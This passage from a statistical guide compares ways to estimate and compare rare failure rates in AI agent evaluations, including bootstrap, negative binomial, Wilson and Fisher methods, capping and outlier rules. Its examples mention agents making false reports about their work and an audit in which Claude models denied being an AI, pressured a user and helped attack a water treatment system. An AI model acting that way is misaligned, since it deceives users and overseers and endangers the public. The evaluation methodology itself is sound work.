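Simulations support the suspicion about the bootstrap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, generated artificial evaluation data with known true values and counted how often each kind of interval contained them. The data included cases where most scores were zero. With fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every condition. On paired yes-or-no data, no version of the bootstrap produced intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap did reach 95% on numerical scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew. Arawjo strongly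 advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, yet evaluators keep using them with far fewer clusters: 14 in Agarwal and Jain's main comparison, 15 in García-Carrasco and colleagues' study, 20 in the Vending-Bench Arena study and 24 in Kraishan's.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most benchmarks because of the central limit theorem. The average of many independent draws with finite variance is approximately normal, so the simple formula is enough. This holds for benchmarks with hundreds of clusters, but the theorem isn't much help with only 20 sessions, 17 of which had no failures.

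The clustered standard error is estimated from one squared number per cluster, and it tends to be too small when there are few clusters. Econometricians have studied this problem for decades, and usually start to worry when there are fewer than about 20 to 50 clusters. The problem is worse when some clusters have much more influence than others. Setting B has 20 clusters, and one of them accounts for 95% of the variance.

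A common remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution. For 15 tasks it is 2.14, which widens the interval by 9%. García-Carrasco and colleagues did this for their regression results and still described their intervals as approximate. With 20 sessions, the interval widens by about 7%. This is a reasonable correction for ordinary variation between sessions, but it is far too small to account for a kind of session that the sample missed.

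### The negative binomial

An evaluator willing to assume a form for the variation can fit a model to the counts, usually the negative binomial, which is the same as the gamma-Poisson model described earlier. Its variance is μ + kμ², where k is the parameter earlier written as θ and is about 17 for setting B.

The model assumes that each session has a constant failure rate and that these rates vary across sessions according to a gamma distribution. The asthma study *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) describes patients under this model as having "similar but not identical underlying event rates". That is a poor description of setting B, where a k of 17 means that most sessions have rates near zero and a few have very high ones. Still, the model fits the share of sessions without failures well. With these values of μ and k, it predicts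 82%, and the observed share in B was 85%.

Twenty sessions are too few to estimate k precisely. Removing the extreme session lowers the estimate from 17 to zero, and the estimate for setting A is also zero. The figure of 17 comes from matching the observed variance, but maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, gives about 22. A 95% interval based on the likelihood runs from about 7 to more than 100.

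The width of the interval depends heavily on where k falls in that range. In this model, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate is √[(1/μ + k)/n]. The 95% interval for B's rate runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it if k is 7, and from about 1/80 of the estimate to about 80 times it if k is 100. Statistical software usually calculates the interval as if its best estimate of k were the true value.

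Regression programs normally also assume that k is the same in both settings. Fitting the model to the shared example with that assumption gives a k of about 13 and a rate for B that is 10 times A's (95% interval 0.8 to 126, p-value about 0.08). But assuming a common k rules out an interesting possibility, that the setting changes how failures cluster.

Sun and colleagues also note that when events are few, the program that fits a negative binomial may fail to find a solution, or may give rates far from the observed ones. They propose a method that assumes no particular distribution. It divides each patient's event count by the average follow-up time, so the pooled rate is an ordinary average over patients. Standard formulas then give its standard error, and the test compares the logarithms of the two rates. In simulations with samples of 400 and 1,000 patients, the test's false alarm rate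 stayed close to the intended 5%, rising only slightly when k was 14.

The method is unreliable with twenty sessions per setting, which is well outside that range. On the shared example it gives p = 0.03, with B's rate between 1.2 and 83 times A's. If the extreme session had 280 false reports instead of 28, the p-value would fall to about 0.00006, even though the evidence would still come from one session. This happens because the log of the ratio keeps rising as that session's count grows, while the standard error of the log rate barely changes. Welch's test compares the rates themselves and does not have this problem.

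| Method | Independent unit | p-value for the shared example |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss test on events | Event | 0.0000014 |
| Log rate ratio (Sun and colleagues) | Session | 0.03 |
| Negative binomial with one k | Session | 0.08 |
| Welch's t-test | Session | 0.35 |
| Permutation test | Session | 0.81 |

Analyzing the data by session instead of by event removes most of the false confidence, but the remaining methods still disagree widely. The permutation test needs the fewest assumptions, so its result deserves the most weight. An evaluator who chose a method after seeing this table could report either a significant tenfold increase or no evidence of a difference, which is a good reason to choose the method before running the sessions.

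### Beta-binomial and mixed-effects models

The negative binomial puts no limit on the number of events, but a 50-turn session cannot contain more than 50 failing turns. The beta-binomial model respects this limit. Each session has its own probability that a turn fails, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Given that probability, turns fail independently. If the average probability is p, the variance of the count over m turns is

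m·p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The last factor is the design effect from the previous section. With B's intraclass correlation of 0.53, the fitted beta distribution has most of its weight near 0, a little near 1, and not much between. This means that nearly every session has almost no false reports, and a few are full of them.

Agents' success rates can have a similar shape. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, examines four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA. A model usually passed all of its attempts at a task or none of them. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly, so the paper uses a beta-binomial, in which each task has its own success rate.

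Mixed-effects models allow for more than one source of variation. A model for the coding agent might set the logarithm of a session's failure rate equal to the sum of a baseline, an effect of the setting, a random effect for the session, and, if several sessions share a task, a random effect for the task. The random effects usually follow normal distributions. Mixed-effects models are the standard approach when an evaluation repeats each task, and the guide to the evaluation package from tidyverse, a collection of statistical software, recommends them for that case.

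The baseline in these models is a problem for anyone who wants to count every event, because it describes a session with a typical random effect rather than the average over all sessions. If the random effects have standard deviation σ on the log scale, the average rate is the typical rate multiplied by exp(σ²/2). When σ is 2, that factor is 7.4, so an evaluator who reports the typical rate leaves out most of the failures that users will see. Converting the typical rate to an average requires σ, which is about as hard to estimate from 20 sessions as k is.

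### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Luettgau and colleagues argue that the methods Miller recommends need more data than many agent evaluations can provide. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, and t-tests become unreliable below roughly 20 to 30 data points per group. They instead propose hierarchical Bayesian models, which they say remain stable with fewer than 20 data points.

A hierarchical Bayesian model has several levels, such as an AI model's overall success rate, its rate in each subject area, and its rate on each test within an area. The evaluator first states a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data produces a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterward. Rates at the same level share a distribution, so an estimate based on little data moves toward the average of its group.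 This is called partial pooling, and it makes sense when the groups resemble one another, because each then provides some information about the rest.

It can also change the quantity being estimated. Luettgau and colleagues combined 1,257 coding questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47%, with 6,768 reasoning questions, on which it scored 84%. Counting every question equally gives about 78%. Their model estimated overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two areas, and they consider 78% an overestimate. They are right if the two areas matter equally, but a company whose users ask five reasoning questions for every coding question will see a score close to 78%. The argument for counting every event depends on the sample having the same mix as actual use, which an evaluator can ensure by weighting the areas to match.

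Their rule for comparing two models would be risky for rare failures. They compare the intervals that contain the most plausible 95% of each posterior. They conclude that the models differ if the intervals do not overlap, and that the models perform equivalently if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. An evaluator might apply this rule to intervals like those the bootstrap gives for the shared example, roughly 0 to 0.3 for A and 0 to 4.35 for B. A's interval lies inside B's, so the evaluator would declare the settings equivalent, although B's rate could well be ten times as high. A better approach is to calculate the posterior for the difference in rates and check whether nearly all of it lies within a margin too small to matter.

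The claim about small samples also needs care. Luettgau and colleagues' example of scarce data has only ten attempts per task for each model, but 11,650 observations in total, so the estimate for each task can draw on data from many others. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, also use a hierarchical model for small evaluations, and group related prompts by how similar their meanings are. An evaluator with 20 sessions in each of two settings has much less data to draw on, so the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

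In a simplified calculation, earlier evidence changes the estimated effect of extreme sessions by a factor of almost 50, even though the 20 new sessions are the same. Suppose the evaluator begins by treating every possible frequency of extreme sessions as equally likely. After one extreme session in 20, the posterior mean is 2/22, or 9%. At 28 false reports each, such sessions would add about 2.5 events per session to B's rate. If the evaluator had already seen 1,000 sessions under comparable settings with no extreme session among them, the posterior mean would be 2/1,022, or 0.2%, and extreme sessions would add about 0.05 events per session.

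Luettgau and colleagues reply to such worries that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can challenge it. They also recommend checking what data a prior would predict before using it. For a rare failure, the evaluator should also report the result under several priors. If the answer changes as much as it does here, the best use of a hierarchical model may be to include earlier sessions of the same agent, since those provide evidence about how often extreme sessions occur.

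## The case for counting affected sessions

An evaluator can avoid most of these modeling choices by counting a session as affected if it contains at least one failure, however many it contains. In the shared example, 3 of 20 sessions are affected under each setting. The session with 28 false reports counts as one of the three under setting B.

The main advantage of counting affected sessions is that no single session can dominate the result. With 20 sessions, each can change the affected share by at most 5 percentage points, however many false reports it contains, whereas one extreme session multiplied B's pooled rate by 14.

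Counting affected sessions also reduces the error from missing an extreme session. If one session in 20 is extreme, a sample of 20 that happens to include none will badly underestimate the pooled rate, but its share of affected sessions will be only about 5 percentage points too low, well within the margin of error for that sample size.

Each affected session counts once, however many failures it contains, so the evaluator doesn't need an intraclass correlation for turns or a value of k. If the sessions are independent, the number of affected sessions follows the well-studied binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

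### Three intervals for a share

For 3 affected sessions out of 20, the usual normal-approximation interval extends from −0.6% to 30.6%. Three other intervals avoid negative values and perform much better in small samples.

The **Wilson interval** contains every possible true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The standard error comes from the possible true share instead of the observed share, so it does not shrink to zero when no session fails. With x affected sessions out of n and z = 1.96, the limits are

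[x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The Wilson interval is centered on the share the evaluator would get after adding about two affected and two unaffected sessions to the data. It is a good default for reporting the affected share in each setting. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that repeat a task only a few times.

The **Clopper-Pearson interval** comes directly from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the share at which 3 or more affected sessions would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the share at which 3 or fewer would. It contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, which makes it suitable for a safety claim that must not understate the risk. This guarantee makes the interval wider. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that many statisticians regard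 it as the "gold standard", but that it is overly conservative unless n is quite large.

The **Jeffreys interval** is the middle 95% of a Bayesian posterior, Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The prior is Beta(½, ½), which puts the most weight on shares near 0 and 1. The interval is usually narrower than Clopper-Pearson, and it is useful when an evaluator wants to use the posterior in a further calculation, such as the expected number of affected sessions after release.

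The table gives each interval for 3 of 20, and its coverage (how often it would contain the true share) if that share were 5%.

| Method | Interval for 3 of 20 | Coverage at a true share of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.6% to 30.6% | 64% |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% | 92% |
| Jeffreys | 4.4% to 34.9% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.2% to 37.9% | 98% |

The normal approximation does so badly because 36% of samples contain no affected sessions, and its interval then runs from 0% to 0%.

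### Fisher's exact test

An evaluator can compare two settings with Fisher's exact test, which is the permutation test applied to yes-or-no scores. The evaluator keeps the total fixed at six affected sessions and calculates the probability of each possible split between A and B if the labels were arbitrary. The p-value is the combined probability of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. The observed split, three in each setting, is the most likely, with a probability of 34%, so the p-value includes every split and p = 1.

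Each true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. With six affected sessions in total, only a split of six to none would have been statistically significant (p = 0.02).

Fisher's test is also conservative. A small study has only a few possible splits, so the possible p-values are far apart and rarely fall just below 0.05. If the true share of affected sessions is 15% in both settings and each has 20 sessions, the test gives a false alarm about 2% of the time, not 5%. This caution reduces its ability to detect real differences somewhat.

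### When the normal approximation fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured how well different kinds of interval work in small evaluations. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) In their simplest experiment, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They built intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

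In small datasets, the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior were accurate at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. All the methods converged as the datasets grew.

Other simulations show the size of the shortfall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that, with a sample of 20, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation averaged 85.1% coverage, against 95.3% for Wilson intervals. Coverage can be well below the average in some cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifiers with high success rates, which is mathematically the same as simulating low failure rates. With samples below 50, coverage was often under 90% and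 sometimes 60% or lower.

For a single share, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one. For a comparison, they recommend drawing many pairs of values from the two posteriors and taking the middle 95% of the differences. In the shared example, this gives an interval of about 22 points on either side of zero, which is more useful than p = 1. But their uniform prior describes a rare failure poorly. When they simulated rates that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though they improved quickly with more data.

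Miller advises that the normal approximation is enough for most benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues agree for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. They add that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, which seems reason enough to prefer them.

For rare failures, even "a few hundred" sessions is too low a threshold, because the normal approximation's accuracy depends on the number of affected sessions as well as the total. If an evaluator runs 1,000 sessions and the true share is 0.3%, about three sessions will be affected. The normal-approximation interval will contain the true share only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval.

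### Sessions that share a task

All of these methods assume independent sessions. Scoring each session once removes the clustering of turns within sessions, but sessions on the same task may still tend to fail together. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, reports both Wilson intervals and cluster bootstrap intervals for trials that shared a prompt and a game. The bootstrap intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

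An evaluator can correct for clustering and still use the Wilson formula. Anglin divides the sample size by the design effect, then reduces it further to account for the small number of clusters. Suppose 15 of 100 sessions are affected, with five sessions on each of 20 tasks and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, which leaves 45 effective sessions, and the second adjustment reduces this to 40. The Wilson interval widens from 9–23% to 7–29%. In Anglin's simulations with 20 clusters of about 30 texts each, a closely related interval had 94.7% coverage with both adjustments and 93.0% with only the first.

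Running one session per task avoids the problem. If the evaluator then runs both settings on the same tasks, they can use McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that were affected under one setting and not the other. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. In Arawjo's simulations of intervals for a paired difference, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

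### An audit of Claude models

In 2026, researchers tested seven models against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They divided the constitution into 205 testable rules. For each rule, an auditing agent called Petri pressured the model in a scenario of up to 30 turns. A judge scored each transcript, and Claude models reviewed the suspicious ones to confirm or reject a violation. Each transcript counted at most once, even when the model broke the rule in several versions of the scenario.

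The table gives the two-sided p-value from Fisher's test for each pair of Claude models, with the number of transcripts that contained a confirmed violation.

| | Opus 4.6 (7 of 238) | Opus 4.5 (9 of 204) | Sonnet 4.5 (15 of 205) | Sonnet 4 (30 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 (4 of 205) | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.017 | < 0.0001 |
| Opus 4.6 | | 0.45 | 0.047 | < 0.0001 |
| Opus 4.5 | | | 0.29 | 0.0003 |
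| Sonnet 4.5 | | | | 0.017 |

Six of the ten pairs differ significantly at the 5% level. One of the six, Opus 4.6 against Sonnet 4.5, would not be significant under the method some evaluators use, which doubles the smaller tail instead of adding up the probabilities of the unlikely splits and gives a p-value of 0.058.

Ten tests also create ten chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, and only three pairs pass: Sonnet 4 against each of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Shaffer's procedure, a less strict correction that Arawjo includes in a statistics package for evaluators, passes the same three pairs. So the audit gives strong evidence that these three newer models violate the constitution less often than Sonnet 4, but it can't rank the three.

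According to the researchers, Anthropic gave special training on the constitution to those three models but not to Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5. The comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 are therefore more informative about what caused the improvement, but none of them is statistically significant after the correction. The researchers did not attribute the improvement to the special training, since good general training could also explain the trend.

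They also ran GPT-5.2 at two levels of reasoning effort against OpenAI's equivalent document, and concluded that effort matters quite a bit. They found violations in 14 of 197 transcripts at low effort and 7 of 197 at medium effort. The rate is twice as high at low effort, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.18, so the result is a reason to run more sessions but doesn't yet establish a difference.

The p-values also depend on the review of transcripts and on whether the violations are independent. Claude models confirmed only 4 of the 20 suspicious transcripts from Sonnet 4.6, and three more confirmations would have raised the p-value against Sonnet 4.5 from 0.017 to 0.12. In four of the seven violations by Opus 4.6, the model denied being an AI, under different but related rules. These four might be better counted as one weakness that the audit found four times.

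Fisher's test also doesn't account for every model facing the same rules. McNemar's mid-p test does, and it would give a p-value of 0.012 for Sonnet 4.6 against Sonnet 4.5 if the two models broke entirely different rules, or 0.0005 if Sonnet 4.5 also broke all four rules that Sonnet 4.6 broke.

### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

The main argument for counting every event instead of affected sessions is that the affected share does not reflect how bad each session was. The usual reply is to report severity separately. The pooled rate per session equals the affected share multiplied by the average number of events in an affected session, which is 0.15 × 1 for A and 0.15 × 10 for B. The whole observed difference comes from the second factor, which for B is an average of three numbers (1, 1 and 28). Reporting the two factors separately shows the reader both the possible problem and how little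 evidence there is for it.

But a setting can change the second factor too. In the looping experiment by Chen and colleagues, summarizing the agent's history raised both factors, so counting only affected runs would have underestimated the effect.

Another reply is to raise the threshold for counting a session as affected. The audit graded each violation from 1 to 10. Sonnet 4.5's violations ranged from a 3, for pressuring a hesitant user about a medical appointment, to a 9, for detailed help with attacking a water treatment system. If only grades of 7 or higher count, Sonnet 4.5 has three violations and Opus 4.5 has four, so their order reverses. Neither order means much with so few cases, but the reversal shows why an evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the results.

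### Longer sessions have more chances to fail

If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a false report, the probability that a 50-turn session contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. For a 200-turn session, it is 18.1%. Higher reasoning effort can lengthen sessions, so differences in session length can easily distort a comparison between effort levels.

Suppose high effort lengthens sessions from 50 turns to 200 and leaves the rate per turn unchanged. With 200 sessions at each effort level, the evaluator can expect about 10 affected sessions at low effort and 36 at high effort. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value below 0.001.

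Whether this result is misleading depends on the question. A user who runs one session per job is more likely to receive a false report at high effort. But the result would mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether high effort makes false reports more likely on any given turn.

A complementary log-log model corrects for length. If a session has t turns and fails at a constant rate λ per turn, the probability p that it is affected is 1 − exp(−λt). Rearranging gives −log(1 − p) = λt, and taking logarithms again gives

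log(−log(1 − p)) = log λ + log t

The evaluator fits this equation to the yes-or-no scores, with log λ equal to a baseline plus an effect β for high effort. The number of turns is the exposure, or the amount of opportunity to fail. The ratio of the high-effort rate per turn to the low-effort rate per turn is exp(β). In the example, −log(1 − p) is 0.05 at low effort and 0.20 at high effort. Dividing by 50 and 200 turns gives 0.001 for both, so the ratio is correctly 1.

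The model assumes that turns are independent and equally risky, at least until the first failure. Loops and repeated claims after that don't harm the correction, because the session already counts as affected. But differences between sessions can bias it. Suppose the sessions' underlying rates vary as much as the estimate for setting B implied (θ = 17), and the average rate per turn is still 0.1% at both effort levels. Most failures then occur in a few failure-prone sessions, so extra turns add fewer newly affected ones, and the affected share rises from 3.6% at 50 turns to only 8.3% at 200. The model's estimate of the rate per turn would be about 40% lower at high effort than at low effort, although the true rates are equal.

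The timing of failures can cause a larger error. If the agent makes false reports only in its final summary, extra turns add no risk. In that case, 5% of sessions might be affected at each effort level, and the correction would make high effort look about four times as safe per turn.

With enough data, the evaluator can check the assumption by estimating a coefficient for log t instead of fixing it at 1. A coefficient near 0 would mean length hardly matters. This check requires many affected sessions of varied length within each setting, so it won't work in a study with three affected sessions per setting. A simpler option is to score only the first 50 turns of every session, which gives both settings the same exposure but misses failures that tend to come late.

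## The case for limiting the weight of extreme sessions

Some evaluators prefer a compromise between counting every event and counting affected sessions. They count events but limit how much any one session can change the result.

Their main argument concerns accuracy. The mean squared error of an estimate, which is its average squared distance from the true value, combines bias and variance:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

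The pooled rate has no bias, but its variance in a study of 20 sessions can be very large. Capping lowers any count above a set limit to that limit, which adds some bias but removes most of the variance.

Suppose 10% of sessions contain one false report and a small share contain 28. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each rate in a study of 20 sessions. The last column gives the study size at which the two rates are equally accurate.

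| Frequency of 28-event sessions | True rate per session | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, capped at 3 | Equally accurate at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.128 | 0.21 | 0.07 | About 1,230 sessions |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.26 | About 23 sessions |

Supporters of capping have in mind the case where extreme sessions are very rare. The cap then makes the rate almost three times as accurate and adds a bias of only 0.025. If one session in 20 is extreme, the capped rate still has a slightly smaller typical error, but nearly all of that error is bias, because the capped rate averages about 0.25 instead of 1.5.

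The case for capping is stronger when comparing two settings than when estimating one rate. If extreme sessions are equally common under both settings, capping lowers both rates by the same amount on average, so the bias cancels in the difference. Pooled rates, however, remain unstable in a comparison. If one session in 20 is extreme under both settings, in 46% of studies with 20 sessions per setting, one setting will have at least one extreme session and the other will have none. The pooled rates will then often differ by a factor of ten or more, even though the settings are identical.

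### Capping in online experiments

Companies that run websites have long used capping. In a typical experiment, they show two versions of a page to random groups of users and compare a measure such as revenue per user. Most users spend nothing and a few spend a great deal, so the data look rather like counts of a rare failure.

*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (2014) draws on thousands of experiments at Amazon, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Microsoft. One of its rules is that a group needs 355 × s² users before its average is close enough to normally distributed for the usual confidence intervals to be reliable. Here s is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the data are. Revenue per user at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had a skewness of 17.9, so each group needed about 114,000 users. Capping revenue at $10 per user per week reduced the skewness to 5.2 and the requirement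 to about 9,700 users.

With the same number of users, the capped measure could detect a change 30% smaller than the uncapped measure could. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so capping helped about as much as doubling the number of users would have.

A cap is less helpful to an evaluator with 20 sessions per setting. Setting B's counts have a skewness of 4.1, so by the same rule its average would need about 6,000 sessions. A cap of 3 reduces this only to about 3,500. The rule doesn't apply to the difference between equal-sized groups with the same distribution, because their skews cancel. An evaluator testing a new model may also have no earlier sessions to use in choosing a cap, whereas a search company can use long records of what users spend.

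A cap on false reports is also riskier than Bing's cap on spending, because the reports it ignores may be the worst failures in the study. When Bing ignores spending above $10, it loses some information about revenue, but nobody is harmed.

### Trimming, capping and other robust estimators

Statisticians call an estimator robust if a few extreme values cannot change it much. The simplest robust estimator is the **trimmed mean**, which leaves out the most extreme sessions. Dropping the top session from each setting leaves each with two false reports in 19 sessions, so the rate ratio is 1.0. Deleting only the 28-event session gave 0.70, because that removed a session from B and none from A.

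**Capping**, also called winsorizing, keeps every session but limits how many false reports each one can contribute. With a cap of 3, B has 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 false reports against A's 3, a ratio of 1.67. For any cap c from 1 to 28, the ratio is (2 + c)/3. A cap of 1 is equivalent to comparing affected shares and gives a ratio of 1.0, a cap of 10 gives 4.0, and a cap of 28 or more changes no counts, so it gives the pooled rate ratio of 10. The result therefore depends on the cap, and the evaluator has no good way to choose one from the 40 sessions.

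Capping makes the comparison more precise. With a cap of 3, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.40 to 0.18 events per session, and Welch's 95% interval narrows from [−1.6, 4.3] to [−0.27, 0.47]. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.84 with the cap and 0.81 without it, so neither version provides evidence that the settings differ.

The **median** is the count of the middle session, and it is 0 in both settings. It stays at 0 until half of the sessions contain a failure, so it is useless for rare failures but works better for common ones. *A refined continuity correction for the negative binomial distribution* (2021) proposes fitting the negative binomial using only the sample median. In simulations, this method did slightly worse than maximum likelihood on clean data, but much better when 1% of the counts came from a distribution scaled up a hundredfold. It could not distinguish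 setting A from setting B, because their medians are the same.

**Huber's estimator** behaves like the mean for ordinary sessions and limits the pull of extreme ones. The mean is the value m for which the deviations xᵢ − m add up to zero. Huber's version first limits each deviation to the range from −c to c. With c = 3, the equation for setting B is

17(0 − m) + 2(1 − m) + 3 = 0

so m = 5/19, or 0.26. Setting A has no deviation larger than 3, so its estimate is the ordinary mean of 0.15, and the ratio is 1.75. It would be the same if the extreme session had 2,800 false reports. Software usually sets c as a multiple of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that is 0 in both settings, so the evaluator would have to choose c by hand.

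**Median-of-means** divides the sessions at random into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. One extreme session can distort only one group's average. With five groups of four sessions, the random grouping gives each setting a 56% chance of an estimate of 0.25 and a 44% chance of 0, so the two settings would get different estimates about half the time. The method is more useful in large studies. If one session in 20 is extreme, each of five groups of 400 sessions would contain about 20 extreme sessions. The estimate would then be close to the true average, while a capped mean would stay too low however many sessions the evaluator ran.

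| Method | Setting A | Setting B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate per session | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Huber's estimator, c = 3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.75 |
| Capped at 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Top session trimmed | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.0 |
| Median-of-means, five groups | 0 or 0.25 | 0 or 0.25 | Varies |
| Median | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

### Outlier rules

Many researchers prefer to identify outliers with a rule, remove them, and analyze the rest as usual. The common rules suit measurements that vary fairly evenly around a typical value, but give strange results when most counts are zero.

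The most popular rule for removing outliers in psychology uses z-scores (Karch, 2024, *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*). A session's z-score is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually remove sessions with z-scores beyond 2 or 3. A less common rule uses the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. It removes any session that is above the upper quartile or below the lower one by more than a set multiple of that range. Another rule uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Grubbs' test compares the largest z-score with a critical value that assumes normally distributed data. For 20 sessions and a 5% significance level, that value is 2.71.

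The table applies each rule separately to settings A and B.

| Rule | Removed from A | Removed from B | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score above 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| z-score above 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Grubbs' test, once | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Grubbs' test, repeated | 0 | 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

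Depending on the rule, removing outliers leaves A, B, or both with no failures. The interquartile range is 0 when fewer than a quarter of the sessions contain a failure, and the median absolute deviation is 0 when fewer than half do. A cutoff set at a multiple of either is then also 0, so both rules remove every session with a failure as an outlier and leave a failure rate of zero.

The z-score has the opposite problem in very small samples. If one session out of n has x events and the others have none, the mean is x/n and the standard deviation is x/√n. The session's z-score is therefore

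(n − 1)/√n

whatever the value of x, and no session can score higher than this. For ten sessions the limit is 2.85, so a cutoff of 3 can never remove anything. For 20 sessions it is 4.25, and B's extreme session scores 4.24.

Extreme sessions can also inflate the standard deviation enough that none of them exceeds the cutoff. If two sessions out of 20 have 28 false reports each and the others have none, both are 2.92 standard deviations above the mean, so a cutoff of 3 keeps them. An evaluator using this rule would discard the extreme session from a setting that had one but keep both in a setting that had two.

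Grubbs' test gives misleading results here because the counts are far from normally distributed. In a setting with a single false report in 20 sessions, the affected session scores 4.25, and the test identifies it as an outlier. In setting B, the test first removes the 28-event session. If the evaluator repeats the test on the remaining sessions, as researchers often do, it also removes the two sessions with one false report each. The test removes none of setting A's three failures, because three similar sessions raise the standard deviation enough to lower their scores to 2.32. The evaluator would conclude that only A has any failures.

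### Exclusion and false positives

Removing outliers also makes the usual tests produce too many false alarms. The deleted sessions contributed much of the variance, so the standard error calculated from the rest is too small. In *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) simulated data resembling those of psychological studies, with no real difference between two groups. After automatic outlier removal, a t-test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 20% of the time. The increase was especially severe when researchers could change the cutoff after seeing how it affected the result.

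The false-alarm rate can be higher still when researchers apply the exclusion rule separately within each condition. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) surveyed recent articles in a psychology journal and found that both this practice and applying one rule to all the data together were common. André then drew simulated samples of 50, 100 or 250 from one distribution and split each at random into two groups, so that any significant difference was a false alarm. The distributions were normal, normal with added outliers, or strongly skewed, and he tested rules based on z-scores, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation, with several cutoffs. Removing outliers within each group produced false alarms in as many as 43% of cases, while removing them across both groups did not raise the rate.

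A calculation for rare failures gives a similar result. Suppose 20% of sessions contain a single false report under both settings, and the evaluator runs 20 sessions of each and removes any session whose z-score within its setting is above 2. This rule removes all the affected sessions in a setting if there are three or fewer, and none if there are four or more. A result of 3 affected sessions against 5 therefore becomes 0 of 17 against 5 of 20, and the p-value from Fisher's test drops from 0.69 to just under 0.05. Two identical settings would appear significantly different in about 30% of studies.

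Applying the rule to all 40 sessions at once prevents this, because it then removes every failure from both settings or none from either. André recommends such procedures, which he calls blind to the hypothesis. Karch showed that they work only if the groups have the same distribution. He gave both groups the same mean but made one group's variance four times as large, a typical ratio in published data. With skewed data, a cutoff of 3 and a sample size of 250, the rule produced false alarms 61% of the time. It removed more high values from the more variable group, which lowered that group's average and created a false difference between the groups.

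When the groups truly differed, removing outliers across both groups nearly always biased the estimated difference. In the worst case, the bias reversed the direction of the estimated difference. In some conditions, the nominal 95% interval never contained the true value.

This objection applies strongly to extreme sessions. B's variance is about 290 times A's, far above the ratio Karch tested. Applying a z-score cutoff of 2 or 3 to all 40 sessions removes only the 28-event session, which makes B look safer than A.

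*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a published reply to André, defends removing outliers within conditions when removing them across conditions would worsen selection bias. The right procedure depends on how the bad data arose. For an AI session, finding this out usually means reading the transcript before excluding the session.

Bakker and Wicherts, as well as Karch, recommend using tests that are less sensitive to extreme values instead of removing those values beforehand. They mainly suggest the Yuen-Welch test, which compares trimmed means and adjusts the standard error for the trimming. Researchers commonly trim 20% from each end. With 20 sessions, that removes the four highest counts, which include every failure in either setting. Both trimmed means and both standard errors are then 0, so the test statistic cannot be computed.

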